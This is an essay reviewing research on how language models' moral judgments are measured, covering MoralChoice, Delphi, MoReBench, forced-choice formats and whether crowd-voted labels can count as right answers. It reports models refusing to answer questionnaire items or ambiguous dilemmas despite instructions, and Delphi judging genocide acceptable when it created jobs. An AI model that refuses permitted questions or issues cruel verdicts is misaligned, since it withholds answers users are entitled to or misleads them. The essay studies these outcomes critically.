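Researchers sometimes use the consistency of a model's answers as another substitute for confidence. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 28 models. Its dataset, MoralChoice, is still in use and contains low- and high-ambiguity scenarios, each with two possible actions.

The scenarios are based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In a low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 of these, and the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the researchers dropped scenarios that the majority found ambiguous.

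In one high-ambiguity scenario from Scherrer and colleagues, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model write 2,000 more, and selected 680 after a manual review. Annotators marked which rules each action broke but were not asked which action was better. The "high ambiguity" label is therefore the researchers' own judgment, and some of the scenarios may not be contested. In one, a friend is ashamed of her looks after cosmetic surgery, and many people would find it easy to choose between telling her she looks beautiful and giving an honest opinion.

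The researchers asked about every scenario in three ways. The model had to answer A or B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no when asked if it preferred one action to the other. They presented the two actions in both orders, which made six question forms, and collected ten answers per form for high-ambiguity scenarios and five for low-ambiguity ones.

A program then matched each answer to an action by looking for an exact match, then for common variations, then for words with the same stem. The share of valid answers matched to an action is that action's "action likelihood", and the average of this share over the six forms is its "marginal action likelihood".

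Averaging over the forms matters because a model may respond to the layout of the question. A model that always picks the first action listed has a marginal likelihood of 0.5, the same as an undecided model, even though its answer to each form is completely predictable. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty within each form separately from consistency across forms.

Their treatment of refusals is less satisfactory. They told models not to start with phrases such as "I cannot", and excluded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a form, they set its likelihood for that form to 0.5. With ten answers to one form, this leads to odd results:

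| What the model does | Recorded likelihood of action 1 |
|---|---|
| Refuses ten times | 0.5 |
| Picks each action five times | 0.5 |
| Refuses nine times and picks action 1 once | 1.0 |

A model that consistently refuses to answer looks undecided, but if it answers just once in ten tries and refuses the rest, it looks certain. Scherrer and colleagues did report refusal rates separately, and found that some models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2, refused relatively often on the high-ambiguity scenarios despite the instructions.

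Most of the 2023 models chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in high-ambiguity ones. The low-ambiguity exceptions often involved sports or games. For example, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly.

A few models had clear preferences on the high-ambiguity scenarios, with splits averaging about 80% to 20%. Four of them, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and PaLM 2, agreed closely with one another (correlations of at least 0.75) but hardly at all with the open-source models. All four refused to assist the mother's suicide. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had made these models both decisive and similar, but their survey couldn't test this.

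### The same dilemmas with a detail changed

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios from MoralChoice. They used 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios and wrote up to three variations of each where possible. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang's leader. The variations mention further deaths and crimes the killing could prevent, describe the hostages' terrified screams, or make the hostages "your family".

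Nearly all models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually obeyed the rules shifted about as much as the others. Without the added details, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards obeying the rule in the median scenario, and newer models tended to do so more strongly. The models were also more decisive than those of 2023, although the two studies used different selections of scenarios.

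Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted most when the person at risk was close to them (12 points), then when the story was more emotional (11) and when it spelled out the consequences (8). Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models. GPT-4o mini agreed best with people on the original scenarios, but only on 65% of them, counting "ambiguous" as a possible answer. Each person saw one version of each scenario, so each version got only about 33 answers, and some of the mismatch is probably noise.

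If a model would let the gang leader live to obey the rule but kill him to save family, "it depends who the hostages are" describes its answers better than either action, but the forms don't allow that reply. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that a binary choice also leaves out compromises and requests for clarification. They added a language model to the matching program to detect refusals better, and most models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time. However, they kept the rule that scores a form with no valid answers as 0.5.

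### What forcing a choice changes

The best evidence on forced answers comes from research on a political questionnaire. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts designed to make the models pick an option.

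Röttger and colleagues gave the questionnaire to ten models without that pressure. Four gave no valid answers, and no model gave them more than 76% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Scoring all 100 as refusals would have misdescribed nearly all of them.

They also tried increasingly forceful prompts, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers, while Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompts included threats. So the way models are pushed to answer partly determines which of them have any "views" to report.

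In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. Röttger and colleagues had also told the models to take a clear stance in the free text, so these reversals show the effect of the format more than that of forcing. They all went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the models tended to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presented.

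Those models are now old, but the available options also affect answers in newer moral tests. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-way dilemmas, which substantially changed what models chose. They often took the compromise, though rarely when someone's safety was at stake. A model forced to pick one of two options may therefore be giving its second choice.

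Models don't always use a neutral option when they have one, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models flip a coin instead of choosing between patients. They almost never did, whereas people often hesitate over such choices. A choice made when a neutral option was available is better evidence of a settled preference than a forced choice.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced answers as a consistent way to compare millions of responses, which would be too expensive to collect as free text. Forced answers are reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but they are a poor guide to what users will read, since users seldom tell a chatbot to answer only A or B.

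### How graders recognise a hedge

Free-text answers need a grader, usually another language model, and the grader can assign a side to an answer that didn't take one. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that language models used as graders turned abstentions and hedged answers into verdicts for one side.

Graders also need to define hedging. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 that counts opposing arguments, caveats and expressions of uncertainty all as hedging. This works for measuring how direct a response's argument is, but it can give an accurate account of why people disagree the same score as vague qualifications.

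Counting hedging words is even cruder. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for uncertainty in models' moral explanations, they had to remove "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from their list because they checked 200 uses and found no real hedges. Most of the uses were verdicts, such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

The conversation rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives credit for phrases that limit a claim, including "it depends", but scores empty filler towards zero. A grader may not apply it reliably, though. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), words expressing certainty or doubt affected the judgments of all five models tested, but stronger models were less susceptible.

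### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

When several verdicts are defensible, a scorer can grade a model's reasoning. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for responses to 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria a response meets. A response gets the highest score if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

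In one dilemma, the best climber on a Himalayan expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the team can push on for medical research or turn back. The rubric gives +3 for a clear conclusion and −3 for claiming that either option is universally correct, so a good answer should take a position without pretending that the case is easy.

This rubric's 20 weights add up to 51 points, ignoring signs, which makes it possible to work out what hedging would earn:

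| Response | Points satisfied |
|---|---|
| Covers every consideration and justifies a conclusion | 51 of 51 |
| Covers every consideration but reaches no conclusion | 43 of 51 |
| "This is a hard choice with good arguments on both sides" | little more than 6 of 51 |

The last response gets its 6 points for avoiding the two things the rubric forbids. Empty hedging therefore earns very few points under this rubric, but a response that thoroughly surveys the considerations without reaching a conclusion loses only 16% of the points.

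That may be fair when a model is advising someone. The instructions for writing criteria allow an adviser to end by explaining the trade-offs between several good options. A model acting on its own will more often need a definite answer, because an agent in control of the expedition has to choose between pushing on and turning back.

Chiu and colleagues found that some models lost points for indecision. They scored the reasoning each model produced before its final answer, or a summary of it where the company hid the original. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 68% for GPT-5. The researchers noticed that Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps.

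They also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two groups scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This is encouraging, since scoring against a majority label would have marked one argument in each pair wrong.

Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so an alternative score multiplies the result by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. A model whose responses average 4,000 characters gets a quarter of its original score. This discourages padding, but it also penalises careful answers that have to be long.

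Rubrics have a version of the gold-label problem, because someone has to decide which considerations count. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that many *MoReBench* criteria are too specific, although the instructions called for points that most good responses would include. They used GPT-5.4 to apply that standard, with another model reviewing its changes, and rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

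Some of the original criteria probably penalised good answers for leaving out one person's favourite point. But more general criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores don't by themselves show that the models reason well. After the rewrite, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 89.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The test barely separates the two, so it may mostly measure whether a model can list the relevant considerations.

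Zhu and Lazar accept that the rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning given for it. A response could list every reason to turn back, recommend pushing on and still get most of the points. Researchers could test for this by submitting deliberately bad answers, including one whose conclusion contradicts its argument and one that says only "it depends". If either scores well, the rubric needs fixing before anyone uses it to rank models.

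## Whether a crowd verdict can count as the right answer

Most moral datasets score a model's answer as right or wrong against a label chosen by vote. Whether a vote can supply the right answer depends on what the label is supposed to mean.

### Four things a gold label can claim

Three of the five annotators called the cancelled move "wrong". A dataset maker who publishes that as the gold label could be making any of these claims:

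| Claim | What it needs besides the vote |
|---|---|
| Most of these annotators answered "wrong" | Nothing, if the makers counted properly |
| Most people in some population would answer "wrong" | A large, representative sample, and a question that everyone understood alike |
| A suitable procedure endorses "wrong" | An argument that this vote was a suitable way to settle this question |
| Cancelling really was wrong | Evidence that these annotators tend to be right about such cases |

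Five people are too few to establish what a population thinks, but a good survey could. No survey, however large, can show that cancelling was wrong without a premise about morality, for instance that most people judge promises correctly. The claim about procedure needs a premise about fairness instead, and it can be true even if the verdict is mistaken, just as voters can accept an election result they think is foolish.

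*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tests whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the ETHICS labels, which it treats as an "operational normative reference" and not as objective moral truth. Many readers will take movement away from a label as a moral failure, but labels treated this way can only show that the model moved.

Users of a dataset often can't tell how strong a claim its labels support. *Position* (2026) argues that every ground truth is a human construction and points out that researchers have no standard way to document the limits of crowd-made labels. This gap matters most for popular benchmarks, because almost none of their users helped make them.

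### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021. A visitor who typed "killing a bear" got the answer "It's wrong", and one who added "to save a child" got "It's okay". The public sent it more than four million queries within months.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describe how they trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. They drew all of these from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, and took over the annotators' judgments as they were. Templates then turned each judgment into a question or statement with an answer:

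| Source | Input | Answer Delphi learned |
|---|---|---|
| A rule from Social Chemistry 101 | It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Yes, it's ok |
| The same rule, with its judgment reversed | It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | No, it's ok |
| A harmless act from ETHICS | I used the food with permission | It's good |
| A social media post marked as offensive | Posting [the post] | It's bad |

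The Norm Bank contains far fewer opinions than examples. About 87% of its examples come from Social Chemistry 101, which has 292,000 rules, so each rule supplied about five examples on average. Social Chemistry has only 365,000 sets of ratings for those rules, or 1.25 per rule. So for most of the Norm Bank, the "crowd verdict" is a rule that one worker wrote and one worker rated, without any vote.

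The templates also changed some of the verdicts. ETHICS labels record only whether an act is wrong, but using food with permission came out as "good", which is a stronger claim than "not wrong". Posting something offensive came out as a bad act, although the original annotators had judged whether the post was offensive, not whether posting it was immoral.

Delphi's main result was 92.8% accuracy on unseen examples from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues measured this by asking three crowd workers whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and taking the majority vote. A worker can find "it's rude" plausible without agreeing with it, so this test is a little lenient. But a separate test, apparently scored automatically against the labels, gave a similar 93.2%. GPT-4, which had no training on the Norm Bank, got 79.5%. Delphi had clearly learned to predict these judgments, including on inputs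 that nobody had labelled.

Delphi's answers may reflect the values of the particular people who labeled its training data. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi reworded versions of standard morality questionnaires. Its answers gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty to one's group, much as those of young, liberal North Americans tend to. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire and the researchers had to compare the values by how it responded to mild negations. Still, the pattern fits what is known about the annotators, who were mostly white, educated Americans.

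### Whether a machine can give a verdict without endorsing it

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people judge and makes no claim about what they ought to do. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues reply that a system that issues moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend. They argue that calling an act wrong ranks it below the alternatives, and that a visitor who reads "It's wrong" is being told what not to do. They had made the same argument in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), soon after Delphi's release.

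Talat and colleagues also deny that averaging opinions can find moral answers. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close, which anyone could check by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no comparable measurement, and they call it a category error to treat the two alike. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on a crowd from one of those places could learn discrimination as the correct answer.

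Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi leaves no room for moral argument, which they call "populism without democracy". Societies gave up slavery because people disputed what most of their neighbours accepted. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with, since no annotator saw the case and the developers don't vouch for the answer.

In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without prescribing them. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments are a poor basis for a single moral framework, because the framework would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues also replied to this argument, saying that the initial judgments can conflict even if the final principles can't, just as a scientist can start from conflicting measurements.

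The reply about inconsistency is right in principle, although Delphi has no procedure for resolving the conflicts. The survey comparison is weaker. The World Values Survey reports what share of people in a country gave an answer, whereas Delphi presents the answer without attributing it to anyone, and a disclaimer on the website doesn't fix that. However, the problem is how Delphi's answers are worded, not the prediction of moral opinion as such. An answer like "most of our annotators would probably call this wrong" would be a checkable claim about opinion, and much of the objection would no longer apply.

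### Correcting the crowd with principles

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues base their method on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics", in which a philosopher collects many people's judgments of particular cases and looks for the principles behind them. By 1971 he had concluded that theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can overrule common judgments and can also be revised in light of them. Jiang and colleagues accept this and agree that a model built only on crowd judgments will inherit the crowd's prejudices. They don't claim that Delphi completes Rawls's method.

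Rawls's standard for evidence was stricter than the Norm Bank's. He accepted only judgments that competent people felt certain of and that other competent people shared. The cancelled move would have failed that test, much as it fails an agreement threshold.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may have been descriptions of an unjust world.

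They tried two corrections:

- They took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. Retraining on the results reduced the errors on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.
- They combined Delphi with ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, the philosopher whose rules also underlie MoralChoice. The combined system judges a case, its parts and several paraphrases, looks for contradictions among the results, and settles on the most consistent verdict. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative queries from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

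If the Norm Bank's labels defined the right answers, that 2.0% would be only a loss. Jiang and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile, which makes sense only if they have some other standard of a good answer. Some of the errors they wanted to fix also didn't come from annotators. Delphi labeled genocide "okay" if it created jobs, though presumably no crowd worker had made that judgment.

Jiang and colleagues claim that learning from examples lets researchers use less of their own moral judgment, but the corrections bring that judgment back, because somebody has to choose the principles that overrule the examples. Few people would object to choosing human rights. But human rights don't settle whether to keep a promise to a friend or see a brother, so this kind of correction protects people from prejudice but does little to resolve most contested cases.

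### Whether a benchmark presupposes moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. Their main argument has three steps:

1. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore assumes that there are moral facts and that its makers have access to them.
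3. Philosophers seriously dispute whether there are any. Emotivists think that calling an act wrong expresses a feeling, and error theorists think that all such claims are false.

They conclude that AI researchers are taking for granted something that needs a defense. People's opinions can't provide that defense, because the fact that people would do something doesn't show that a machine ought to. They add that moral dilemmas are especially unsuitable as test items, because philosophers design them to expose tensions between theories, and a good one has no agreed answer.

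The argument works against anyone who reads a score on ETHICS as a measure of how ethical a model is. It doesn't apply to a benchmark whose stated aim is to predict opinion, since there are facts about what people think. The inference from "there are no objective moral facts" to "there is no ground truth" also needs more support. If societies construct moral standards, an act can still violate them, and a label can be right or wrong about whether it does.

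LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no dataset can cover the world's endless unusual situations, and that a rare mistake could be a terrible one. This argument would apply even if there were moral facts. It is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, but the same limit applies to any test, including useful ones. A driving test can't cover every road, but it still screens out some bad drivers.

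They propose talking about values instead of ethics, because the word "values" leads people to ask whose values are meant. For a dataset, that would mean stating whose judgment each label records. A label such as "wrong, according to three of five crowd workers" is clumsy, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a moral fact.

### What a right-or-wrong score discards

A score computed from gold labels gives every mismatch the same weight. A model that disagrees with the labels on 50 items out of 1,000 scores 95%, whether it sided with 49% of people on 50 close calls or approved of 50 cruel acts that almost everyone condemns.

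The label also leaves out the minority's reasons. Two annotators excused the cancelled move because the brother's visit was so short, and someone who condemns the move could argue with that reason. If the label is only "wrong", no one can see the reason to respond to it, and a model trained on the label learns nothing about when that reason would outweigh the others.

A plain label also omits any conditions on the verdict. Delphi learned to account for many conditions, but only those stated in the question. It labeled mowing the lawn late at night rude, but fine when the question added "if you live in the middle of nowhere". A person asking about their own lawn may not know which detail to mention.

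Finally, opinions change, as Jiang and colleagues illustrate with indoor smoking, which was once normal in much of the world. If support for a verdict falls from 55% to 45% over ten years, the correct label flips, and a model that hasn't changed starts getting the item wrong. Dating the label, as MMLU does by specifying American standards in 2020, makes clear which opinions it records, but not which way they were moving or whether that year's minority had the better argument.

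### Matching verdicts, different reasons

A model can match a label for reasons that few annotators share. Machidon and colleagues compared the reasons people and models gave. For three of the five kinds of ETHICS item, both groups chose their reasons from the same fixed lists.

Annotators and models differed most clearly on items that pair a duty with an excuse. In one, somebody is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the duty, while all the models marked it morally wrong. Across these items, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common classification, at 37.9%. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

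The models also underused promise-keeping, the principle that annotators cited most often on these items. On everyday scenarios, the models cited respect more than people did (25.7% of mentions against 18.4%). A model that gives more weight to disrespect than to a broken promise might excuse a speaker who cancelled the move with a gracious apology.

It would be easy to make too much of this, though, because people disagree about reasons as well. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 here:

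| Overlap in the moral principles chosen | Everyday scenarios | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Between an annotator and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A model's reasons differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's do. The three companies' models are strikingly similar to one another. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so a different pool might have been closer to the models or further from them. And a reason a model ticks on a form may not be what produced its verdict.

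Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that predicting moral verdicts isn't moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it mathematically competent. They class Delphi as a system that predicts verdicts without reasoning morally. The analogy is strongest for someone who thinks moral questions have answers independent of what people believe. It is weaker for someone who thinks a community's standards make an act wrong, because on that view knowing those standards is a large part of moral competence.

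One study tested moral reasoning directly by giving six language models and some members of the public five tasks for each moral scenario: pick out the features that mattered, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any information they would still want. Crowd workers then compared the responses in pairs. On 12 published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o did best at picking out what mattered, and the study estimated that its response would beat the human one about 58% of the time.

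Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at finding what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response would beat the public's only about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. The researchers had picked the best of several human responses to each scenario, which favors the humans, but they did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the results changed.

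These models are old now, and newer ones may well do better. The more lasting lesson is that whoever writes a dataset scenario of two or three sentences has usually removed everything irrelevant, and has therefore already made part of the moral judgment by deciding which details matter.

The study still has the problem of crowd verdicts, however, because a crowd decided whose reasoning was better. On average, 72% to 73% of the judges preferred the same response in a given comparison. Eight people choosing at random would average 64%, because the larger side always has at least half, so the judges' agreement was only about 8 to 9 points above chance.

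### The case for a single label

Many moral cases aren't contested. In Machidon and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on roughly 82% of items. Evaluators don't need a theory of moral truth to mark a model down for approving of torture, so objections to gold labels on close calls don't apply to clear cases.

Systems also have to act. An assistant managing someone's calendar must either cancel plans with a friend or keep them. Whoever trains or tests the assistant has to specify what it should do, and doing so gives the case a single label.

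Preserving disagreement also has a moral drawback. If 40% of annotators approve of refusing to rent to Roma families, a soft label of 0.4 makes this look like a respectable minority opinion. Jiang and colleagues argue that no system can represent every viewpoint, and note that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights excludes some people's views by ruling out slavery. This is a serious argument for firm labels on some items, but not for letting a majority choose them. Where most people share the prejudice, a majority vote would make it the right answer, so protecting the families requires a principle that the vote can't override.

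A majority vote can also be a fair way to decide, even though it doesn't prove the answer right. When people have to live under one rule and can't agree on it, counting each person equally is often the best they can do, and it gives the losers a reason to go along with a result they still think is mistaken. But annotation mostly lacks the conditions that make a vote fair. The people who will live with an AI system's behaviour didn't choose the annotators. The annotators usually didn't deliberate, may not have known what their answers were for, and can't reopen the question later. A company could come closer to a fair procedure by letting users or their representatives vote on the standards, publishing the result and allowing appeals.

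### Three readings of a 60/40 split

Suppose a large, careful survey finds that 60% of a country's people think cancelling the move was wrong and 40% don't. They all read the same story and meant the same thing by "wrong". What the split shows still depends on what one thinks morality is:

| | Realist | Relativist | Proceduralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a verdict right | Facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion | The standards of a person or community | A fair way of deciding |
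| Are the 40% mistaken? | Either they are or the 60% are | Not if their own standards permit it | They lost the vote, which isn't the same as being mistaken |
| What would justify a new label | A better argument, or a fact people had missed | A change in the standards, or evidence that people had misapplied them | A new vote, or a flaw in the old one |

A realist can treat the survey as evidence, but its strength depends on how reliable and independent the respondents are, the two conditions in the Condorcet jury theorem. Jiang and colleagues suggest, without committing to it, that averaging moral judgments might approach the truth as averaging guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar. Most realists would want to hear the reasons on both sides before giving a 60/40 split much weight. Even if the majority answered "wrong," a model that answered "not wrong" might be correct.

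Relativists disagree about whose standards determine the right answer. If each person's own standards do, both groups in the survey can be right, and a single label makes no sense until someone specifies whose standards it applies. If the community's standards do, there may be one right answer, but it needn't be the majority's. A community can be committed to keeping promises while most of its members make an exception that their own principles don't support. The split could also mean that the community has no settled standard for promises of this kind, in which case neither label would be correct.

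A proceduralist cares more about how a result was reached than about the margin. A 60 to 40 margin that would decide a fair election has no authority in a poll that nobody agreed to be bound by. If the country had adopted the result as a rule for its public chatbots, a chatbot that told users cancelling was fine would be breaking the rule, even if its answer was correct.

All of them could accept a label that read "60% of adults in this country, asked in 2026, judged this wrong", but they would still disagree about what a chatbot should tell the person who cancelled.
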